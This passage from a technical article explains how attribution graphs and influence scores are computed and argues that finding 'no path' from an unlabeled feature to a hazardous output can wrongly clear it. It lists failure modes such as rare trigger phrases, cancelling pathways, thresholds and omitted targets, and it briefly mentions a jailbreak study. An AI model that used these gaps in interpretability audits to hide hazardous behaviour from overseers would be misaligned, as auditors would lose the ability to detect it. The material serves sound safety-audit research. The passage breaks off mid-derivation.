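# Arguing that a network feature is benign because no causal path links it to hazardous outputs

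## Unlabeled features, safety audits and the argument from no path

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers split a network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. In large language models, they mostly work with *features*, which are directions or units inside the network that are active on a small share of inputs and that researchers treat as building blocks of its computation. Some features have an obvious description, such as "Texas" or "the start of an acronym". Neither people nor automated tools have found an adequate description for others, and a safety auditor who looks inside a model has to decide what to do about these unlabeled features.

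An auditor can try to clear an unlabeled feature without knowing what it means. The auditor traces the model's computation, finds no significant causal path from the feature to any hazardous output, and concludes that the feature is benign. This no-path argument rests on a principle from the theory of causal graphs that is close to true by definition. But the principle applies only under certain conditions, and it is unclear whether a real language model, and the graph somebody has drawn of it, meet them.

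### Transformers and their features

A language model takes in text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a long vector of numbers, the *residual stream*, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes to the stream by adding the result of another linear map. After the last layer, a final linear map, the unembedding, turns the stream into logits.

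The network alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several heads that work in parallel. A head's QK circuit determines which positions it attends to, and its OV circuit separately determines what it copies from them. MLP layers process the information at a single position with many neurons. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, so a layer near the bottom of the network can directly affect one near the top. Because layers read from and write to the stream linearly, one can compute the strength of that connection by multiplying the output matrix of the first layer by the input matrix of the second. Elhage and colleagues call the result a *virtual weight*.

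Neurons would be the natural parts to study, except that a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, on which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as each feature is active only rarely, by giving them overlapping directions. *Dictionary learning* tries to undo the overlap. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that researchers train on a model's activations. In the form that Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) use in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, it maps an activation vector $x$ to a much longer vector $z$ and back again:

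$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

The nonlinear function $\sigma$ keeps the entries of $z$ from going below zero. Training minimizes $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes large entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry $z_i$ gives the strength of one feature on the current token, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction.

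A *transcoder* is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so that it can replace the layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a *cross-layer* version, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

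### Why some features have no name

Dictionary learning finds a direction for each feature and the passages of text on which it is active, but it doesn't name the feature. Nobody reads through 30 million features by hand, so the naming is automated. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the standard procedure: a language model reads passages where the feature is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. If the predictions are good, the description is kept, but only as a hypothesis about the feature.

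Ameisen and colleagues found that the easiest features to label are those near the input that respond to particular words and those near the output that promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Labels can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For two-digit addition, the researchers could plot each feature's activity over every possible sum, and they found numerous mistakes in labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They ask how much worse the errors must be for the dozens of subtly different features related to refusing requests, where no such plot is available.

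A feature may lack a label for several reasons. It may be an accident of the dictionary. *DECODE* (2026) describes features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, where another feature is active instead, and pairs of features that divide up mathematical terms with no discernible logic. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes features that tend to reappear when researchers train a new dictionary from those that do not. Descriptions of the stable features reached a perfect score on new text about 4.5 times as often as descriptions of the unstable ones. Other features are dense, meaning they are active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens, and are hard to identify from example passages. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these reflect real computation, though researchers had long suspected that they were artifacts too.

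Auditors should worry about a real feature that tracks something for which people have no ready concept. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition using a Fourier transform, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Nobody can distinguish this case from the accidents by the missing label alone. Newer tools such as natural language autoencoders, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines, do not settle the question either. These use one adapted copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words. Their developers list confabulation among the limitations, so a fluent description may still be made up.

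### From what a feature means to what it does

A label mostly records what activates a feature, but an auditor cares about the feature's downstream effects. Sharkey and colleagues treat explaining what activates a component and explaining its effects as separate tasks, and evidence for one explanation is weak evidence for the other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, illustrates the distinction with sentiment. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, it may let researchers steer the sentiment of the model's output, or it may be what the model itself uses to determine sentiment, and each claim needs its own test.

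Nourbakhsh and colleagues show that a feature can predict a model's wrong answers without reliably causing them. Using eight datasets and two of Google's Gemma 3 models, they found many features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They then intervened on the best candidates one at a time, setting each feature to zero, setting it to its average value, or pushing it upward. Candidates in the question and answer-option text moved the model's preference between right and wrong answers further than randomly chosen active features did. But the answer itself rarely changed, and the direction of the effect was not stable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. A rival selection method that they adapted for comparison did worse in another way, since 95.5% of the features it relied on failed a screen for dependence on things like prompt format and answer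 letter. An auditor who judged features by what they correlate with would therefore flag harmless ones. We can't tell from labels whether that auditor would also pass dangerous ones.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines *circuit tracing* as trying to find the features inside a model that helped cause a given output, and to work out how those features acted on one another. Its main product is the *attribution graph*, a diagram for a single prompt. The nodes are tokens, active features and outputs, and the edges show the direct effect of one node on another. A feature's influence score, computed from the edges, sums the strength of all its paths to the chosen output.

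Given such a graph, the no-path argument runs as follows. The graph contains no path of significant strength from feature F to the *hazard target* H, the output or measure of output that represents dangerous behavior. Without such a path, changing F cannot significantly change H. A feature that cannot significantly change H is benign, so F is benign.

Researchers have mostly used attribution graphs to find a mechanism and then confirm it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call their case studies existence proofs, meaning evidence that a certain mechanism operates in a certain context, and they report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That rate is good enough for finding mechanisms, since the other prompts waste only effort. Even a graph that misses half the mechanism can contain a genuine path, which researchers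 can then check by intervening on the model. But the no-path argument relies on what the graph lacks, so a graph that misses half the mechanism makes every feature look safer than it is.

### The causal-graph principle

The second step of the argument, from "no path" to "cannot change", comes from the general theory of causal models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains it with a gas grill. The knob setting and whether the gas is connected determine the gas level; the gas level and the igniter determine the flame; the flame and whether there is meat on the grill determine how well the meat cooks. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its direct effect produces a directed graph. A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and a variable's *descendants* are the variables that directed paths from it lead to.

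To *intervene* on a variable is to set its value by some outside means that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. Suppose the gas is on high and somebody forces the flame to low. The meat now comes out rare. The knob and the gas level stay where they were, because no arrows lead from the flame back to them. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, call the general rule *intervention locality*:

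$$\mathrm{CHG}(I(A)) \subseteq \mathrm{DE}(A) \cup A$$

The left side is the set of variables whose distribution changes after an intervention on $A$, and $\mathrm{DE}(A)$ is the set of $A$'s descendants. An intervention on $A$ replaces only the mechanism that produces $A$, so a change can reach another variable only along a directed path from $A$. In a correct and complete causal graph, therefore, intervening on a node with no directed path to a target cannot change the target.

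Applying the rule does not test whether the graph is correct and complete. A person who forgot the arrow from gas level to flame would reason validly from the graph but wrongly conclude that turning the knob has no effect on the meat. The grill model also leaves out oxygen, which is harmless as long as there is enough of it, because the equations assume that every variable outside the model stays fixed at a value for which they hold.

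### Why a transformer almost never has "no path"

Taken literally, the first step of the argument is false for nearly every feature in an ordinary transformer, because all the features write to the same residual stream and everything later reads from it. For two features of a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight is the inner product of the later feature's reading direction with the sum of what the earlier feature writes in the layers between. That product is zero only if the two vectors are exactly perpendicular. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a large model has millions of features but at most tens of thousands of residual stream dimensions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat all the features as connected, including pairs that are never active on the same text. The unembedding also reads from the stream, so a feature generally has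 some direct connection to the logits too. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, by a factor that depends on the stream's overall size, so even a perpendicular write slightly affects everything downstream.

There are exceptions, but they do not help an auditor much. Elhage and colleagues point out that attention heads work in small subspaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so they can easily write to completely separate ones and not interact. The order of computation also rules out some paths. A feature in the last MLP layer that is active on an early token cannot affect the prediction at the end of the prompt, because no attention layer remains to move the information there. But when the same feature is active on the final token, it writes directly to the residual stream that the unembedding reads.

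"No path", then, has to mean "no path above some size", and the argument inherits whatever uncertainty there is about the size.

### Three claims that sound alike

An auditor who reports "no path" might mean that no connection exists, that every connection falls below a threshold, or that an experiment showed no effect. These claims are easy to confuse, but an experiment can show an effect when every connection is below the threshold, or show none when some connection is above it.

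In a linear system that Mazaheri and colleagues use, shown here without noise, $X_1$ affects $X_3$ directly with strength $\alpha_{13}$. It also affects $X_2$ with strength $\alpha_{12}$, and $X_2$ affects $X_3$ with strength $\alpha_{23}$. The total effect of $X_1$ on $X_3$ is $\alpha_{13} + \alpha_{12}\alpha_{23}$, which is zero when $\alpha_{13} = -0.2$, $\alpha_{12} = 0.5$ and $\alpha_{23} = 0.4$. An experimenter who changes $X_1$ will then see no change in $X_3$, although two paths connect them, with strengths $-0.2$ and $0.2$. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives a medical example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. The two effects can cancel, but the direct effect reappears when pregnancy is held fixed.

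Mazaheri and colleagues argue that such cancellation is very likely in engineered and evolved systems, because these contain pathways whose function is to stabilize something. Transformers may have them too. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that clear parts of the residual stream by reading their contents and writing the negative. If such a component masked a feature's effect on a hazardous output, ablating the feature (setting its activity to zero) would show no effect until it was tried on an input where the masking failed.

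A null result also depends on how strong the intervention is and how small a change counts as an effect. *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (2024) defines an intervention as revealing a path only if it shifts the target's distribution by more than some $\epsilon$. In simulations with ten variables, Mazaheri and colleagues found that shifting a variable by one standard deviation of the noise was too weak for their tests to detect effects reliably, whereas shifts of five or more standard deviations let them recover the graph better than rival methods did. Noise is a smaller worry in a language model, since a forward pass on a fixed prompt gives nearly the same numbers every time, but the auditor still has to decide how small an effect counts as none.

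The threshold claim can fail even when no paths cancel. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and a feature has a hundred separate paths to the target, each with a strength of 0.01 and the same sign. Each path is below the threshold, but their combined strength is 1.0.

### The six premises

Getting from "this graph contains no strong path" to "this feature is benign" takes six premises. Each can fail while the other five hold.

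1. **The hazard target covers the danger.** A failure would be a feature with no path to the opening words of a harmful answer, which the auditor traced, and a strong path to computer code with a concealed flaw, which nobody thought to trace.

2. **The small effects that the graph omits stay negligible together.** If this fails, many connections that are each too weak to keep push the same way and between them tip the output. *How much* one leaves out can matter a good deal: in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights from a one-layer transformer worsened its prediction loss by 0.01 nats (the unit of that loss), and removing 85% worsened it by 0.1.

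3. **No node is missing.** The failure here is a path that runs through a piece of computation the dictionary never captured, so that the graph has a gap where the model has a link. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem yet shows recovered features to be a model's unique and complete set.

4. **No channel of influence is missing.** A feature might, for example, change which earlier words the model attends to and bring about a hazardous output that way, while the graph, which takes the attention pattern as given, contains no trace of it.

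5. **The result holds on other inputs.** It would not if a feature had only negligible paths on every prompt in the audit and a strong one as soon as a rare trigger phrase appeared.

6. **The graph matches the real network.** Attribution graphs describe a *replacement model*, in which transcoder features take the place of the MLP layers, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that even perfect reconstruction on the training data would not guarantee that the two work by the same mechanisms. In a failure, the replacement arrives at the model's output by a different route, and the path that is absent from the graph is present in the network.

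## How an attribution graph is computed and influence is scored

Whether a feature has a significant path to a hazardous output depends on how the path is measured. Ameisen and colleagues published the standard procedure in March 2025. Anyone can run it on smaller open models with the open-source library circuit-tracer (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025).

The procedure extends *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained a separate transcoder for each MLP layer and worked backwards from a feature, keeping only the largest contributions at each step. They showed that one feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, multiplied by the dot product of two fixed vectors.

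### Training the dictionary

A cross-layer transcoder has a set of features for every layer of the model. Let $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ be the residual stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, and $\mathbf{y}^\ell$ that MLP's output. The activations of the features at layer $\ell$ are

$$\mathbf{a}^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\,\mathbf{x}^\ell)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}^\ell$ is one feature's *encoder vector*, the direction in the residual stream that the feature responds to. The dot product of that vector with $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ is the feature's *pre-activation*. JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Each feature has its own threshold, which is learned during training.

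The active features then reconstruct the MLP outputs:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

A feature at layer 3 therefore has one *decoder vector* for layer 3 and another for each later layer, and the reconstruction at layer 10 adds up contributions from features at layers 1 to 10. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell - \mathbf{y}^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\right)$$

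where $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, but tanh levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active it costs hardly anything to make it more active. The penalty roughly counts active features. Neither term refers to the model's final output, so an error that would change the next token costs no more than an equally large error that makes no difference.

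With their largest dictionaries, Ameisen and colleagues got a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% on an 18-layer research model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A separate transcoder for each layer would take less compute to train for the same number of features. But models often amplify the same signal in successive layers, and per-layer features then form long chains. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer dictionary collapsed them all into features at layer 1. Short paths help an auditor because one missing feature in a long chain is enough to break the trace.

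The shortcut can leave out causal steps, though. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing one another. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the model really works that way, the cross-layer graph has the wrong causal structure.

### From the model to a local replacement

To build the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model but, at every layer, compute the transcoder's features and overwrite the MLP's output with $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$. They leave the attention layers unchanged. Errors from earlier layers make the inputs to later layers slightly wrong and unlike those the transcoder was trained on, so the errors compound. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts.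 To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for a safety audit. The researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it, and then make two corrections to the replacement:

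1. At every layer and token position they add the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{y}^\ell - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$, as a constant.
2. They freeze the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with the denominators by which the normalization steps divide the residual stream.

All the activations and logits now match the original exactly, but this is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the replacement is accurate. If the dictionary were useless and none of its features were active on the prompt, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$ would be zero everywhere, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, and the match would still be perfect. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

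Attention patterns and normalization are frozen to make the direct effects linear. Both are nonlinear functions of the residual stream, as are MLPs. With attention patterns and normalization held constant and transcoder features replacing the MLPs, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own JumpReLU.

### Nodes

An attribution graph has four types of nodes. Computing its edges requires each node's output vector (what it adds to the residual stream) and input vector (what it responds to there).

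| Node | How many | Output vector | Input vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | One per token in the prompt | The token's embedding | None |
| Feature | One per active feature per position | The feature's decoder vectors, times its activation | The feature's encoder vector |
| Error | One per layer per position | The reconstruction error | None |
| Output logit | One per chosen output token | None | The token's unembedding vector, minus the average unembedding vector |

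The average is subtracted from the logit's input vector because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A feature has a separate node for each token on which it is active. If an unlabeled feature is active on 20 tokens, it appears in the graph 20 times, and an auditor who wants its total influence has to add up the scores of those nodes. The sum doesn't count any path twice, because edges always lead to a later layer, so no path can pass through two nodes of the same feature.

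An inactive feature has no node in the graph, so its absence is not evidence about what it does when active.

Whoever builds the graph also has to choose which output tokens to include. By default, circuit-tracer takes the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.95, or the top ten, whichever set is smaller, so a token that the model was very unlikely to produce gets no node.

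### Edges

An edge from a feature $s$ to a target node $t$ has a weight equal to the feature's activation multiplied by a virtual weight:

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $c_s$ are the source's layer and token position, and $\ell_t$ and $c_t$ are the target's. The formula takes what the source writes at each layer before the target, carries it to where the target reads, and measures how well it lines up with the target's encoder vector. Embeddings and error nodes write only once and have no separate activation, so their formula has a single term and no $a_s$.

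The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how much each number in one vector changes when a number in another vector does. The triangle indicates *stop-gradients*, which make the calculation treat the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants. Information can then pass through the layers in only two ways. It can stay in the residual stream at its own position, unchanged, or an attention head can copy it to another position, which multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the head's attention weight between the two positions on this prompt. A route through the network is a sequence of these steps, and $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the sum over all possible routes.

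A "direct" edge can therefore run through several attention heads in several layers, as long as no other feature comes in between. When Ameisen and colleagues had the 18-layer model complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", features for the word "Digital" activated features that promote saying a D, which activated "say DAG" features. But the "Digital" features also had direct edges to the "DAG" logit, through attention heads alone.

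The part of $w_{s\to t}$ that stays in the residual stream comes from a connection that is the same on every prompt. The rest depends on where the heads attended, which the procedure takes as given.

The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. To see why, consider the residual stream that feature $t$ reads. In the local replacement model, that vector is a sum of token embeddings, decoder vectors and error vectors from earlier layers, each carried forward by a linear map. The feature takes the dot product of this sum with its encoder vector, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Each of those is one edge:

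$$h_t = \sum_{s} E_{s\to t}, \qquad a_t = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(h_t)$$

Ameisen and colleagues use no bias terms in their transcoder, so it adds no further constant. The graph therefore accounts for all of each feature's activity on the prompt, though it may attribute a large part to error nodes.

A program finds the edges one target at a time, running a single backward pass from the target's input vector to get every edge into that target. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that a whole graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. To save memory, they keep only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes. At 235 active features per token, the average for the largest Haiku dictionary, a 32-token prompt would exceed that limit. On longer prompts, an unlabeled feature can therefore be missing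 from the graph even before pruning.

### From edges to an influence score

To convert direct effects into influence scores, the method first takes the absolute value of every edge weight, then divides each by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into the same target. This gives a matrix $A$ in which $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s total absolute input that comes from $s$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

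Matrix multiplication does the adding up. The entry of $A^2$ for target $t$ and source $s$ is $\sum_k A_{tk}A_{ks}$, which is the total strength of all two-step paths from $s$ to $t$. In the same way $A^3$ covers the three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

The graph has no loops, so $A^{n+1}$ is zero once $n$ reaches the length of the longest path, and the series stops. Multiplying out gives

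$$(I - A)(I + A + A^2 + \cdots + A^n) = I - A^{n+1} = I$$

The second bracket is $I + B$, which must therefore be the inverse of $I - A$:

$$B = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Finally, a graph usually has several output tokens, so Ameisen and colleagues weight each one by the probability $p_o$ that the model gave it:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_{o} p_o\,B_{os}$$

In a complete graph, the influence on any output traces back to nodes without inputs, which are the tokens and the error nodes. Their shares of that influence add up to 1, and the researchers use this to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes.

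### A toy graph

In this invented graph, an unlabeled feature $u$ and a known feature $b$ feed a feature $m$, with raw edge weights of 0.2 and 1.8 respectively. There are two possible output tokens, $H$ and $R$. The model gives $H$, which would begin a harmful answer, a probability of 0.03, and its incoming edges have weights of 1.0 from $m$ and 1.0 from an error node $e$. $R$ would begin a refusal and has a probability of 0.97, with edge weights of 3.0 from $b$ and 1.0 from $e$. For simplicity, the graph omits whatever activates $u$ and $b$.

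The inputs to $m$ sum to 2.0, so $u$'s share of $m$ is $0.2/2.0 = 0.1$ and $b$'s is 0.9. The inputs to $H$ also sum to 2.0, so $m$ and $e$ each have a share of 0.5. For $R$ the sum is 4.0, which gives $b$ a share of 0.75 and $e$ a share of 0.25. Only one path leads from $u$ to $H$, and it goes through $m$:

$$B_{Hu} = 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$$

No path leads from $u$ to $R$. Weighting the outputs by probability gives

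$$\text{influence}(u) = 0.03 \times 0.05 + 0.97 \times 0 = 0.0015$$

| Node | Influence on $H$ | Influence on $R$ | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ (unlabeled) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| $b$ (known) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.741 |
| $m$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.015 |
| $e$ (error) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2575 |

So $u$ accounts for 5% of the input to the harmful token but only 0.15% of the weighted total. The weighted score measures how much $u$ contributed to the model's likely output on this prompt, a refusal. That helps explain the refusal, but it's the wrong measure for an auditor who wants to know what could produce the harmful answer. Circuit-tracer's default rule would give an even more misleading result. $R$ alone covers more than 0.95 of the probability, so $H$ would get no node and $u$ would have no path to any output.

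Even the 0.05 can understate the effect of $u$, because $m$ has a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.9. Removing $u$ lowers the pre-activation of $m$ from 2.0 to 1.8, so JumpReLU returns zero and $H$'s logit loses the whole 1.0 it received from $m$. This loss is ten times what the influence score would suggest, since a proportional response would lower $m$'s activity by 10% and $H$'s logit by only 0.1. The edges account exactly for the pre-activation of $m$, but they don't show how close it was to the threshold.

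Normalization can also hide a feature's effect. An influence score is a share of all the absolute inputs to the target, including inputs that cancel one another, so a small score does not guarantee a small effect. Suppose two more features feed $H$, one with a weight of $+50$ and the other with $-50$. They cancel, so the logit and the effect of removing $u$ stay the same. But the absolute inputs to $H$ now sum to 102 instead of 2, so $u$'s influence on $H$ drops from 0.05 to about 0.001.

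Absolute values also erase the direction of an effect, so a feature that suppresses $H$ gets the same score as one that promotes it equally strongly. For an audit this errs on the safe side, since the auditor will at least look at the feature. Ameisen and colleagues mention a riskier alternative, setting negative edges to zero. A feature whose only effect is to suppress the refusal token $R$ would then get an influence score of zero, even though lowering the logit of $R$ makes $H$ more likely.

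### Later changes to the procedure

The core of the method has changed little. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) still compute edges from decoder vectors, a Jacobian with frozen nonlinearities, and encoder vectors. But many open graphs use per-layer transcoders because cross-layer ones need more computation and memory. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists ready-made transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters.

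JumpReLU controls the number of active features only indirectly, through the penalty. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces JumpReLU with a fixed budget. For each token, the method ranks the features of all layers together, by pre-activation times the length of the decoder vectors, and keeps the top 360. On the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, this left 27.07% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. JumpReLU left 32.17% unexplained with 452 active features, and 41.2% of the features in its dictionary had stopped activating. The new method gave the middle layers more of the budget because they are the hardest to reconstruct.

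However, the fixed budget makes a graph harder to interpret. A feature's edges still add up to its pre-activation, but whether the feature is active now depends on how it ranks against every other feature on that token. One feature can push another out of the top 360 even when no edge connects them.

Other changes add attention to the graph. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down each attention score into contributions from pairs of features and calculate how much of each edge every attention head carries. To do this, they replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. Effects that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear, so edges lose the exact sum that makes them easy to interpret, and the researchers warn that an attribution may hold only very close to the prompt.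 Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe an extension by OpenMOSS that keeps the transcoders and adds a new type of node for attention. The interpretability site Neuronpedia offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

Software errors can also affect the scores. Decode Research's *Releases* page records that until January 2026 circuit-tracer computed error nodes wrongly for *skip transcoders*, which have an extra linear connection from input to output. This inflated the error nodes and their outgoing edges in some graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. Because every score is a share, inflated error edges make the graph's features look less influential than they are. An auditor who relied on one of those graphs could have dismissed features too easily.

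In February 2026, Decode Research added a simple way to trace back from any token the user names, even an improbable one, or from any direction in the final residual stream, such as the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors. If $H$ were the only target, $u$ in the toy graph would score 0.05.

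## Defining the hazardous output and tracing back from it

Standard attribution graphs trace causal paths to the tokens the model is likely to produce next, but a single token is rarely dangerous. Harm usually comes from a whole answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, or from an action, such as deleting a database the user wanted to keep.

The mismatch between the traced output and the hazardous one is worst on prompts that the model refuses. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model declined. Because its training makes it begin refusals with "I apologize", the researchers traced back from "I" as a proxy for the decision to refuse. The resulting graph explains the refusal, so it need not include features that would have shaped the advertisement, had the model written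 one. The graph may also omit the advertisement's first word, since default settings leave out improbable tokens.

### Tokens as targets

The simplest hazard target is the logit of one token $H$ that would begin a harmful answer. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the final residual stream after normalization and $\mathbf{u}_H$ is the token's unembedding vector, the target is

$$z_H = \mathbf{u}_H^{T}\mathbf{x}$$

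In the toy graph above, this target gave the unlabeled feature $u$ an influence of 0.05.

But a token's probability also depends on the logits of its rivals. The odds between $H$ and a refusal token $R$ depend on the difference between the two logits:

$$\log\frac{p_H}{p_R} = z_H - z_R = (\mathbf{u}_H - \mathbf{u}_R)^{T}\mathbf{x}$$

A trace from $H$ alone misses a feature that only lowers $z_R$, but a trace from the difference finds it.

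The choice of target also changes the scores of features with paths to both targets. A node's edge weight into a difference is the difference between its edge weights into the two terms. In the toy graph, $m$ therefore has a weight of $+1.0$, the known feature $b$ has $-3.0$, and the error node's two edges cancel. The absolute weights sum to 4.0, so $m$'s share is 0.25 and $u$'s influence is $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$. This is half its influence with $H$ as the target, though $u$ and the model are unchanged. With a threshold of 0.03, the auditor would flag $u$ if the target were $H$ and clear it if the target were the difference.

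Both targets require the auditor to know how a harmful answer would begin. The first token may not distinguish compliance from refusal, since "I can help with that" and "I apologize" start with the same one. Even if the auditor guesses the first token correctly, the model may still refuse later in the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, on which Haiku began to comply and then refused at the start of its second sentence.

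### Whole answers as targets

An auditor can instead use the log-probability of an entire harmful answer. For a prompt $q$ and a completion $C$ made up of tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$, this is

$$\log p(C \mid q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(c_k \mid q, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, used a target of this kind in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, without building a graph. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one middle layer and scored each of its features by how much the completion's log-loss $L$ would rise if the activation along that feature's direction were set to its average value. A high score means the feature helped produce the completion.

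Their autoencoders typically have two million features, and testing each one would take a separate forward pass. They therefore approximated the change in loss with a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the activation vector at prompt token $t$, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average activation over many prompts, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mathbf{a}_t$. One backward pass gives $\mathbf{g}_t$, and the rest of the calculation is multiplication. They then sampled a second completion to the same prompt, one without the bad behavior, and subtracted its score. This mostly cancels what the two completions share, such as topic and grammar.

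The subtraction also brings the target close to what an auditor really wants to measure. Let $P$ be the probability that the model gives *any* harmful answer to the prompt. The probabilities of all possible completions add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log p(C)$ over everything the model might write is zero. It follows that

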